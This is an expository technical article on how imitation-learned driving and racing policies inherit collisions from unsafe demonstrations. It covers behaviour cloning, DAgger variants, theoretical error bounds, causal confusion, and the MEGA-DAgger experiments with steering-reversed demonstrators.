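# Collisions Learned from Unsafe Demonstrations in Autonomous Driving and Racing

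## How cars learn to drive from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone else performing it. In driving, each recording pairs a car's sensor readings with the driver's actions at that moment, and the program learns to produce similar steering, throttle and braking. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to keep a vehicle in its lane. Many research systems for road driving still start from human recordings, and small race cars learn the same way from people or from other programs. The program learns the driver's faults as well as the skill, and some of those faults lead to collisions.

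### Policies, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

A policy is the function that controls the car. It takes an observation, such as a camera image or a set of distances measured by laser, and returns an action, such as a steering angle and a speed. Some policies instead return a planned path for the next few seconds. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A rollout is one run of the policy, from the start until the car finishes or crashes.

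A demonstration is the record of one drive, stored as a sequence of observations, each with the action that followed. The demonstrator may be a person at the controls, a scripted program or an earlier trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Most of the literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", which implies skill, and behaviour cloning, the simplest method, assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally.

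Behaviour cloning puts all the demonstrations into one pile of observation–action pairs, ignores their order, and fits the policy to them much as one fits a curve to points. For continuous actions such as steering, the usual measure of misfit is the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/M) · Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − f(sⱼ, θ)‖²

Here M is the number of recorded pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. sⱼ is the j-th recorded observation, aⱼ is the action the demonstrator took there, θ is the policy's parameters, and f(sⱼ, θ) is the action the policy would have taken. The double bars denote the size of the difference between the two actions. Training adjusts θ in many small steps, each of which lowers L a little on a random batch of pairs. If the demonstrator steered 0.30 and the policy outputs 0.25, that pair adds 0.0025 to the sum; an error twice as large adds four times as much. The formula has no term for walls,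 other cars or collisions, so the policy is trained to copy a recorded swerve into a barrier just as it is trained to copy a clean pass.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear policy to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and the policy learned to reproduce the person's joystick position from game images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Extra laps of demonstration did not reduce how often the learner's kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and held almost no examples of recovery. Once a small steering error had carried the kart somewhere the person had never been, the policy had no relevant examples to follow and erred again. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the learner reaches through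 its own errors is called covariate shift, and the resulting mistakes can grow faster than the length of the drive.

### DAgger and its human-gated variant

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels in the places where the learner actually ends up. It begins with a policy from ordinary behaviour cloning. One round then runs as follows:

1. The current policy drives, and the system stores every state it reaches.
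2. The demonstrator labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
3. The new pairs join all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Behaviour cloning fits a new policy to the enlarged set.

The new policy drives in the next round. In early rounds the demonstrator can share the driving. At each step the car randomly executes either the demonstrator's action or the policy's, and the probability of using the demonstrator's falls from round to round. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 pairs. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

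This procedure has two drawbacks on a real car. It puts a half-trained policy in charge of the vehicle, and it asks a person to steer while the car ignores some or all of their commands, even though people steer badly without feedback. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) aims to remove both drawbacks with a human-gated version, in which the learner drives while the demonstrator watches. When the demonstrator judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, they take over completely, bring it back to safety, and return control. Only the demonstrator's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

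Kelly and colleagues tested behaviour cloning, DAgger and a human-gated method on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All three policies started from 10,000 labels, and each method then refined its policy over five more rounds. On a real vehicle facing simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The first two policies each collided about once per kilometre. This is too little driving to rank the methods, and the researchers attach limited statistical weight to the results. Their simulated runs, in which the human-gated method learned faster and more steadily, are somewhat better evidence.

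The takeovers also provide a warning signal. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks side by side and used the disagreement among them as a measure of "doubt". They set a threshold based on the doubt measured when the human had taken over. In simulation, rollouts that began above the threshold had about 7.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.6 for those that began below it.

Both versions of DAgger depend on the demonstrator's labels being right. More rounds bring the learner closer to the demonstrator, whether or not the demonstrator drives well. The human-gated version is arguably more vulnerable to bad labels, since every label it adds comes from a moment of danger. A supervisor who handles those moments badly puts errors into the data where the learner has the fewest other examples. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that, without a near-perfect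 supervisor, the corrections themselves bring unsafe driving into the training set.

### Four kinds of unsafe demonstration

An unsafe demonstration is a recorded stretch of driving that collides, nearly collides, breaks a safety rule, or leads whoever repeats it into a state where a collision is unavoidable. This definition depends on the outcome rather than the driver's skill. Sun and colleagues built faulty racing demonstrators by randomly reversing the steering, and some of the reversed commands took the car past its opponent on the other side without a collision.

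Crashes are the easiest unsafe demonstrations to find, because the recording ends in contact. Finding where the fault began is harder. For some time before impact, the car may be in clear space but already unable to avoid the crash, and each of those frames looks harmless on its own.

Searching recordings for contact won't find near misses, so someone has to choose a threshold, in metres or in seconds to impact, for what counts as one. The threshold depends on the setting, because a gap that is alarming on a residential street is ordinary in a race.

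Some demonstrations break traffic rules without causing harm. If a driver rolls through a red light at an empty junction, the recording shows no sign of danger, and the learner may do the same when the junction is not empty. Deleting every rule breach would remove good driving too, because some breaches are sensible, such as crossing a lane marking to get round a parked van.

The last kind is an act that is safe for the demonstrator but unsafe for the learner, who may see less or steer less precisely. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with small race cars in *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*. Their demonstrator was a program that received the car's exact position and heading, while the learners had only laser distances. When the demonstrator averaged 8.24 metres per second, it lapped without fault in 19.69 seconds,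 but policies from behaviour cloning, DAgger and human-gated DAgger all failed to complete a lap. Only a fourth method, which also learns from the moments when the demonstrator chooses not to intervene, completed one. DAgger and human-gated DAgger had completed laps when they copied slower demonstrators. The experiment does not show how much of the failure came from missing information and how much from copying error.

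### The safe set and the barrier condition

Whether a car is safe depends on its heading and speed as well as its position. A car two metres from a wall is in no danger at walking pace but may be unable to avoid a crash at racing speed. The safe set therefore contains every combination of position, heading and speed from which some sequence of actions still avoids a collision. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call this the maximal safe set, and use "safe set" more loosely for any collision-free region that a car can always remain inside.

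They computed the safe set for a small model vehicle on a closed track, with acceleration and braking limited to 1 metre per second squared. As speed rises, the safe set shrinks inward from the track's edges because the vehicle needs more distance to brake. At the braking limit, it needs about 0.12 metres to slow from 0.5 metres per second to its minimum speed of 0.1, and about 1.1 metres to slow from 1.5.

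Computing the set numerically is practical only when a few variables describe the vehicle. A control barrier function is a cheaper and often more cautious substitute. It is a function h that is zero or positive on a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. In the step-by-step form that Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, use for mobile robots, every state in the set must offer at least one action for which

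h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If h is 1.0 and γ is 0.2, the next value must be at least 0.8. If h drops to the minimum allowed value at every step, it reaches 0.64 after two steps and about 0.11 after ten. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that this minimum decays exponentially. It never drops below zero, so a car that starts inside the set and always takes a permitted action stays inside. A small γ forces a slow approach to the boundary, while γ = 1 permits any next value that is not negative.

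The guarantee holds only if h is a barrier function, and barrier functions are hard to find. In MEGA-DAgger, Sun and colleagues defined h as the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a minimum safe distance. They used the condition as a rough score for recorded driving and did not claim that it proved safety. Because this h does not include speed, a fast car can reach a state where h is still positive but no available action satisfies the inequality. A safety filter can also use the same condition during driving to replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one.

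### Racetracks, simulators and recorded roads

Race cars run closer to their limits than road cars, because a racing driver loses time by staying well within the tyres' grip or leaving generous gaps, as road drivers do. A steering error that would cause a wobble on a motorway can therefore put a race car into the wall. Racing also makes the trade-off between speed and safety unusually easy to measure, since lap times and overtakes can be compared directly with crashes.

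F1TENTH is a platform of one-tenth-scale race cars with a matching two-dimensional simulator. At each step the simulator provides 1,080 laser distance measurements and the car's pose, and takes a steering angle and a speed. Results from the simulator do not fully carry over to physical cars. When Sun and colleagues ran their simulator-trained policies on a physical car at 3 metres per second, none finished a lap. Behaviour cloning covered 6.44 metres, DAgger 8.49 and human-gated DAgger 37.74. The "human" gate in that benchmark was a program that took over whenever its command differed from the learner's by more than a set amount.

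CARLA is an open-source simulator of street driving. It runs in closed loop, so the policy's actions determine what it meets next, and an early error can lead to a crash as it would on a road. Researchers mostly compare policies on standard sets of routes. One of these, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes across 44 interactive scenarios, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026).

NAVSIM, named after the paper *NAVSIM* (2024), uses recordings of real roads instead. *BLUE* (2026) reports that it has roughly 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. The policy is given a recorded moment and plans the next four seconds, and a simple vehicle model follows that plan. All other traffic repeats its recorded movements, so no other car brakes in response to the policy's car. The test also ends before errors can build up over a longer drive.

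*CodeWAM* (2026) gives the scoring rules. The collision score is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it is at fault in hitting an object, and 0 if it is at fault in hitting another road user. The drivable-area score is 1 only if the whole car stays on drivable surface. The time-to-collision score falls to 0 if a short projection of the car's motion breaches a safety margin. The collision and drivable-area scores multiply the total, so a zero on either gives the scene a total of zero. The time-to-collision score is part of a weighted average with progress and comfort.

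The collision scores bunch near the top of the scale and need careful reading. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 97.4 and 97.9 out of 100 for four planners trained on human driving. Because some at-fault collisions still earn half marks, a score of 97.9 could mean at-fault collisions in anything from 2.1 to 4.2 per cent of scenes. A network that receives only the car's own motion, with no camera or laser data, still scores 93.0. The recorded human drivers score 100, which is unsurprising because the surrounding traffic replays what it did around them.

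A second version of the benchmark adds synthetic views from positions the recorded car never occupied. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that scores generally drop on these views for every method tested, as covariate shift would predict. The second version also scores more traffic rules, including signals and driving direction. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), if the human's own path scores zero on a rule, the policy gets full marks for it. This exemption avoids penalizing a policy that has good reason to cross a line, but it also hides any violation the policy has copied from the human in that scene.

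## How imitation passes unsafe driving on to the learner

The behaviour-cloning loss has no term for collisions, so it can be lower for a dangerous action than for a safe one. Suppose a driver drifts towards a wall and steers 0.1 when 0.4 would have cleared it. A learner that copies the 0.1 adds nothing to the squared-error loss, while one that steers 0.4 adds 0.09. The loss also ignores the direction of an error, so 0.05 towards the wall counts the same as 0.05 away from it. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) lists the missing constraints and the missing direction among the main shortcomings of this loss.

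Earlier interactive methods, which let the learner drive during training, still do not account for how dangerous an error is. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that these methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions". The methods treat a disagreement with the expert that ends in a wall the same as one that moves the car a few centimetres in its lane.

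### Error bounds relative to the demonstrator

The standard theory asks how much worse than its demonstrator a learner can be. Let J be the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the learner's average probability, per step, of choosing a different action from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for behaviour cloning

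J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the car can make a mistake. The other comes from covariate shift, since after one mistake the car can incur the full cost at every remaining step. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, so on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

T is large in driving. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy that makes 20 decisions a second, so T is 1,200 for one minute of driving. If such a policy disagrees with its demonstrator once in 10,000 decisions, T²ε is 144, and the maximum possible cost is 1,200.

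For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved a bound that can grow much more slowly:

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner's own policies reach during training. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the future cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. It is small if the demonstrator can recover within a few steps. With u = 5 and the same numbers as before, the middle term is 0.6 instead of 144. If the demonstrator cannot recover from a wrong action, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. A race car at full speed beside a wall is probably close to this case.

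Both bounds add a term that depends on ε to J(demonstrator), the demonstrator's own cost. Reducing ε to zero removes the added term but leaves the demonstrator's cost, including its crashes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this explicit in its set-up, where the demonstrator is "an arbitrary policy, and is not assumed to be optimal".

### A two-sided bound for crashes

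These upper limits alone don't rule out the possibility that a close copy of a bad driver is a good driver, but a short argument rules it out for crashes.

Treat a crash as a single event that either happens during a drive or does not. Let e be the average probability per step that learner and demonstrator choose different actions, measured on the demonstrator's states. Now imagine the same drive run twice, once with each of them in control, with the same chance events in both runs. Until the first step at which their actions differ, the two runs are identical. If that step never comes, either both crash or neither does. The outcomes can differ only in drives with at least one disagreement, and the probability of such a drive is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is T times e. Therefore

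|P(learner crashes) − P(demonstrator crashes)| ≤ T·e.

The general form is a step in Foster and colleagues' proof. They bound the gap in total reward by R, the range of the total reward, times the probability that the two policies ever differ during a drive. They also show that this probability is the same over the demonstrator's drives as over the learner's, so the bound holds in both directions. Scoring a crash-free drive 1 and a crash 0 gives R = 1. The bound grows with T rather than T² because a crash counts once, however early it happens.

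If a demonstrator crashes in 2% of drives of 1,000 steps and a learner has e = 0.00001, then T·e is 0.01 and the learner crashes in between 1% and 3% of drives. If e is ten times smaller, the range narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%, so a learner that copies more accurately picks up the demonstrator's fault as well as its skill. A less accurate learner, with e = 0.0001, could crash in anywhere from 0% to 12% of drives. The bound then no longer shows that the fault has carried over, but it doesn't show that the learner is safe either.

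By the same inequality, a learner that cuts the crash rate from 2% to 0.5% must disagree with the demonstrator at some point in at least 1.5% of drives. That is very few decisions, but nothing in the imitation loss makes the disagreements occur at the dangerous moments.

More recordings from the same driver do not help with this. Foster and colleagues study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy according to how small a probability it gave to the recorded action. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a finite set of N candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short by no more than

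8R · log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded drives. The length of the drive does not appear. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, about 14,000 drives bring the gap down to one percentage point. The proof passes through the same symmetric quantity, so the learner's crash rate closes in on the demonstrator's from below as well as from above.

This analysis depends on two conditions. First, the learner must receive the information the demonstrator acted on, or it may be unable to make e small, a problem that arises with privileged demonstrators. Second, the learner must be able to achieve what counts as "the same action". A steering angle is a real number, and a network almost never outputs exactly the recorded one, so a strict count puts e near 1 and makes the bound uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning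 when Actions are Continuous*, prove that continuous actions cause difficulties beyond how errors are counted. They construct systems with a smooth and consistent demonstrator, in which any small disturbance dies away exponentially if left alone. If a smooth, deterministic learner is trained only on recordings from these systems, its errors in use can exceed its errors on the recorded data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens because the recordings fit two different systems equally well, and a correction that stabilizes one of them destabilizes the other.

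In their simulation of such a system, errors under squared-error cloning built up until the policy did worse than applying no control at all. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time did better, and the accompanying theory shows that the problem is avoided when the recordings spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise describes the older, milder results as poorly suited to continuous control.

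These are worst cases on constructed systems, not measurements of cars. It seems reasonable to rely on the two-sided bound for discrete choices, such as whether to brake or which side to pass on, but to use it only as a guide for steering.

### Reversed labels and averaged swerves

Recorded driving is often inconsistent, and the same view of the road can appear in the data with quite different actions. The policy that minimizes squared error then outputs the average of those actions (Machado and Antonelo, 2026, *Diffusion-2BC*), and that average may be an action nobody took.

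Suppose the right steering angle in some situation is a, and a share p of the labels has the sign reversed at random. If the learner steers x, its expected loss is

(1 − p)(x − a)² + p(x + a)²,

which is smallest at x = (1 − 2p)a. With one label in ten reversed, the learner steers 0.8a. With half of them reversed it goes straight ahead, and beyond that it turns the wrong way. At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.36a² for the weak turn and 0.4a² for the correct one, so training would move even a perfect policy away from perfect steering. Extra data only makes the average more precise.

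At low speed, steering at 0.8a, or 80% of the correct angle, makes the turning circle about a quarter wider, such as 25 metres instead of the 20 the bend requires. The car may still get round, because the correct steering angle increases as it runs wide, and 80% of that larger angle may be enough. A tight corner taken at racing speed leaves less room for that correction.

Good labels dilute bad ones only when the learner's inputs do not distinguish them. If a driver takes the wrong line at one bend every time, and the learner can recognize that bend from the view, it copies the wrong line in full.

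Using absolute error instead of squared error would give the median label, which is exactly a for any p below one half. Kieto's policy uses squared error for steering and, for throttle and brake, a Huber loss, which is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that. The linear part resists outliers, but throttle and brake only range from 0 to 1, so the differences rarely reach it, and the policy averages conflicting labels just as it would under squared error.

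A learner that averages the demonstrated steering can crash even when every demonstration is safe, so screening the data for collisions would not prevent such crashes. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the lane, and half the drivers swerve left and half swerve right by the same angle, their average steering is straight ahead. If 70% swerve right, the average is a swerve to the right at 0.4 times that angle, which may still clip the obstacle.

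At junctions, someone can supply a command such as "turn left" to tell the policy which way to go. Otherwise the policy can output a distribution over actions and sample one from it. Diffusion policies, a popular policy of this kind, start from random noise and remove it in repeated steps guided by the observation, so different starting noise can produce a swerve to the left or to the right. Machado and Antonelo compared squared-error regression with a plain diffusion policy on a toy task in which the learner had to pick a point inside any one of several shapes in an image. Regression missed the nearest shape by 4.02 on average, and the diffusion policy missed by 0.68.

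Their driving results are less clear. They recorded 34 routes in CARLA and did not tell the policies which way to turn. The plain diffusion policy covered less distance than regression on the training map, averaging 52 simulator units against 125, but more on an unseen map, 166 against 71. Adding a squared-error term during training raised the diffusion policy's distance to 305 on the training map and 384 on the unseen one. These figures come from one or two trained models per method, on roads without moving traffic. At junctions, the regression policy repeated a single route and did not obviously drive down the middle. This fits the researchers' remark that a real network may settle on one alternative and ignore the rest. The diffusion policies were slow, taking about 0.3 seconds per action on a desktop graphics card.

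A policy that reproduces the distribution of demonstrated actions also reproduces the bad ones. If 2% of the recorded drivers swerve into a barrier in a given situation, the policy will do so in about 2% of its own encounters with that situation, and over 50 encounters the chance of at least one crash is about 64%. Regression would instead average those swerves with the other actions, producing a slight and perhaps harmless bias. Which method is safer depends on whether the conflicting actions are good alternatives or a good action and a mistake, and the data do not label which they are.

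### Crashes that a perfect demonstrator would not prevent

Covariate shift can make a learned policy crash even when the demonstrator drove safely. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner cloned from human driving approaches a slowing car, keeps its straight-ahead plan and hits the car from behind. The humans had braked in good time, so the recordings held few of the states that come just before a late stop, and the planner never learned how to respond to them. A version of the same planner that learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation slowed down and went around the car. Over the whole evaluation set, the cloned planner's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the other version.

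Kieto reports a similar pattern from early in the CARLA project. A policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving followed the road but collided in roughly one in ten rollouts, with failures clustered where training data were sparse. Kieto saw no collisions in hours of driving with later policies, which were trained on hours of systematically collected routes. This is weak evidence about driving in traffic, because the car was alone on the road and braking occurred in only 2% of the training data.

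Causal confusion, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action rather than on its cause, is harder to spot. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it does not brake, even for a pedestrian who would have made the human driver brake.

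Giving an imitation learner more information can make it drive worse even as it fits the recorded data better. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared two policies that were identical except that only one learned from the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and covered about half the distance. The size of the effect is uncertain because collisions varied widely between runs, with a spread of 5.72 with the history and 2.55 without it, but the policy with the history also needed more interventions.

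*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common forms of failure. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives its recent history learns to repeat its last action. Researchers disagree about whether such failures are a separate phenomenon or covariate shift produced by feedback. Either way, the paper calls the family "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because each fix so far has worked on one instance and none has been shown to transfer to another. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also describes the problem as open in end-to-end driving. It cites the competitive scores of policies that receive only the car's own motion and a navigation command as a typical symptom.

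To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by trying candidates on the road or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the candidates lead to different actions.

Faults inherited from the demonstrator need different remedies from faults the learner develops itself. To tell them apart, researchers can ask what the demonstrator would have done at the last moment when the crash was still avoidable. The fault is inherited if the demonstrator would have acted as the learner did, and the learner's own if the demonstrator would have avoided the crash. This test is imperfect with human demonstrators, who may give better answers afterwards than they gave at the wheel. If the fault is the learner's own, masking the suspect input, such as the dashboard light, helps to separate causal confusion from a lack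 of examples.

### Why DAgger does not correct a faulty labeller

DAgger can correct drift and break the dashboard-light habit, but it cannot correct wrong labels, because its labels come from the demonstrator. If a tenth of the demonstrator's labels have the wrong sign, a tenth of the labels for new situations will too, and the learner will also steer 0.8a in those situations.

A poor demonstrator can also weaken the guarantee by raising u, which measures how much worse the outcome gets if the learner takes a wrong action and the demonstrator then takes over. Someone who drives well in ordinary conditions but panics near a wall has a modest J but a large u, so the guarantee is weaker in the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

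In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use one set of drivers to reach dangerous states and a better driver to show what to do in them. They let partly trained agents and scripted disturbances get a simulated car into trouble, and had a much stronger driver, also a trained program, label every state along the way with the action it would take. Cloning those labels teaches recovery, even though the driving that produced the states was often terrible.

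### When the learner can be safer than its demonstrator

Sun and colleagues conclude from lap times in their racing benchmark that a learner can't outperform its demonstrator. The only learner to complete a lap when copying the fast demonstrator was 0.71 seconds slower than the demonstrator. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out an exception to this limit in theory and tested it on chess.

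If several demonstrators label the same situations and the learner reproduces the mixture of their actions exactly, its average reward is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove that this reward can therefore never exceed the best demonstrator's. The learner can do better by always picking the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, which amounts to a majority vote. For example, it outperforms a single demonstrator who usually acts correctly but picks a random action on a fixed share of occasions, because the correct action is the most probable one in every situation.

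Researchers trained models on the games of human chess players rated no higher than a set limit. With limits of 1,000 and 1,300, the models played at around 1,500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. A model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass its players, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the central condition for surpassing demonstrators is that their errors are uncorrelated. The training data must also cover the situations the model faces at test time.

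This does not contradict the two-sided bound. A learner that copies its demonstrator's usual actions instead of the occasional slips disagrees with the demonstrator at every slip. With one slip per 1,000 steps, T·e is 1 over a drive of 1,000 steps, and the bound allows any crash rate.

For driving, the reversed labels are the favourable case, because with p = 0.1 the most common action is still a, and a learner that picks it steers correctly. Small, unbiased steering errors are easier still, because even squared error averages them out. Errors are harder to remove when drivers share them. Suppose five drivers each choose the wrong one of two actions 10% of the time. The majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if all five make them in the same places.

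Unsafe driving looks more like the second case, where demonstrations share a mistake and the vote preserves it. Drivers who follow too closely mostly do so in the same kind of traffic, and a scripted demonstrator with a flaw repeats it whenever the conditions recur. The moments just before a crash are also rare in the recordings, so there are few examples to outvote a mistake when it could cause a collision. No one appears to have shown the chess result for collisions on a road.

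## Racing experiments with deliberately faulty demonstrators

One experiment on a simulated racetrack comes fairly close to the chess test. In MEGA-DAgger, Sun and colleagues gave a sound racing program a steering fault, trained a policy on the takeovers of five such programs, and counted how often the learner and each demonstrator crashed. The first version dates from March 2023, and they presented the final one at a conference in Edmonton in September 2024. No independent replication seems to have appeared since, though some later racing studies are relevant to parts of the result.

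### A race-winning planner with reversed steering

The learner's car must overtake one opponent in the F1TENTH simulator, and a run ends when the car gets past or hits something. The opponent is a program called the lane switcher, which won the F1TENTH race at a robotics conference in 2022. It divides the track into two lanes and follows one by steering towards a point a short way ahead, a method known as pure pursuit. When it meets another car, it moves to the free lane.

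The demonstrators run the same program, except that they reverse the steering angle with probability P(U), where U stands for undesired behaviour. Changing the random seed produces a different demonstrator with the same P(U).

Sun and colleagues do not specify whether the program draws at every time step or once per run, but their results make independent draws at every step unlikely. At P(U) = 0.5, reversals drawn this way would cancel the steering on average, and the car could hardly follow a bend. Demonstrators with this setting nevertheless overtook in about 65% of runs. These five demonstrators also had consistently different crash rates and tended to crash in different parts of the track, whereas independent draws at every step would have given them similar crash records. Each seed probably produced its own pattern of faults, which recurred from run to run. If so, the experiment tests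 a favourable case, in which one demonstrator often drives well where another fails.

Training follows the human-gated scheme, with one demonstrator supervising each run. The learner is a small network with two layers of 256 units, and its only input is 108 laser distances.

### Cutting out the approach to a collision

MEGA-DAgger adds two steps to this scheme. The first is a data filter, which scores each moment of a takeover with a barrier-like function:

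h = (x_car − x_obs)² + (y_car − y_obs)² − α²

Here (x_obs, y_obs) is the position of the obstacle, such as the opponent or the nearest point on the track's edge, and α is a minimum safe distance of 0.42, presumably in metres. The safety score is the margin by which the barrier condition holds:

σ = h(next) − (1 − γ) · h(current)

Suppose γ is 0.2 and the car is 1 metre from its opponent, so that h is about 0.82. If the gap shrinks to 0.95 metres in one step, σ is about 0.07 and the moment passes the test. If it shrinks to 0.90 metres, σ is about −0.03 and the moment fails it. The score therefore penalizes approaching the opponent quickly as well as being close. Sun and colleagues do not report the γ they used.

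In both the 2023 and 2024 versions, the printed formula has a minus sign between the two squares, where a distance needs a plus. As printed, a wall 1 metre away gives h = 0.82 along the x-axis but −1.18 along the y-axis, so the filter would reject driving because of the compass direction of the track. That is hard to reconcile with the modest share of data it removed from the mildest demonstrator, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

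When σ turns negative, the filter ends the run and also discards the preceding 70 steps, because the car has usually gone wrong some time earlier. Sun and colleagues trained ten preliminary policies with cuts of between 0 and 100 steps, and chose 70 because it gave the most overtakes and the fewest collisions. A fixed cut only roughly locates the start of a fault, and the best length presumably depends on the car's speed and the kind of mistake. Ending the run also excludes any recovery the demonstrator would have made from the dangerous moment, although human-gated training is designed to collect such recoveries.

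To test the filter by itself, they trained learners on one demonstrator at a time, for 1,000 runs at each value of P(U). The control learners used ordinary human-gated DAgger with the same amount of data deleted at random, so any difference must come from which data the filter removed, not how much.

The filter removed 22% of the data at P(U) = 0.1, 34% at 0.5, 57% at 0.8 and 82% at 1.0. Learners trained on filtered data overtook more and crashed less than those trained on data with random deletions, but both groups got worse as P(U) rose. At P(U) = 1.0 the filtered learner still overtook in about 30% of runs, because some reversed swerves are harmless. Filtering can only select from what the demonstrator did, so if good driving is rare in the recordings, the learner gets little data, and some of it is still bad.

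### Choosing between conflicting actions

The second step handles cases where demonstrators act differently in similar situations. After each run, the program compares every new laser scan with every stored one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one scan is a scaled copy of the other and lower when their shapes differ. Scans with a similarity above 0.95 count as the same situation. Within each group, the program replaces all other actions with the one that has the highest combined score.

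The combined score is the safety score plus the car's speed, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, a high speed can outweigh a low safety score. An action that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed (1.1 in total) loses to one that scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for speed (1.2). Sun and colleagues mention that other weights are possible.

This rule avoids averaging a left swerve with a right one if it groups scans correctly. Cosine similarity is a doubtful way to group them, because long distances dominate it and a nearby car changes it little. For example, in one scan, all 108 beams might measure 5 metres except for seven on the left that hit an opponent 1 metre away. In a second scan, the opponent fills seven beams on the right instead. Their cosine similarity is about 0.956, so the rule would treat them as one situation and assign both the same steering. Real scans are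 less uniform, and this calculation does not show how often such errors occurred.

Sun and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 1 switches the rule off, and one that is too low merges unlike situations until the learner fails to learn the task. They got the best results at 0.95, but the 2023 version gives the threshold as 0.99 and reports identical final crash and overtaking rates, so it is unclear which setting produced them.

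### Crash rates of the learner and its demonstrators

For the main comparison, Sun and colleagues used five demonstrators with P(U) = 0.5. They repeated the evaluation in five trials, with these average results:

| Driver | Runs with a collision | Runs with an overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Learner (MEGA-DAgger) | 21.2% | 78.1% |
| Demonstrator 1 | 34.0% | 65.7% |
| Demonstrator 2 | 40.1% | 59.4% |
| Demonstrator 3 | 29.1% | 70.6% |
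| Demonstrator 4 | 39.2% | 60.5% |
| Demonstrator 5 | 31.7% | 68.1% |
| Average of demonstrators | 34.8% | 64.9% |

The learner crashed 39% less often than the average demonstrator and 27% less often than the best one. In a separate count of 200 runs, it crashed 40 times, while the demonstrators each crashed between 51 and 79 times. These counts make a real difference likely, though each crash rate is still fairly uncertain. Maps of the crash sites show that each demonstrator had its own trouble spots, which supports Sun and colleagues' explanation that the learner combined good driving from different demonstrators.

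Beating these demonstrators is a lower bar than it may seem, because all five are damaged copies of one good program. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the undamaged program crashes, and their learner may only have recovered part of the skill that the reversed steering took away. A crash rate of one run in five is also far too high for any use outside a simulator.

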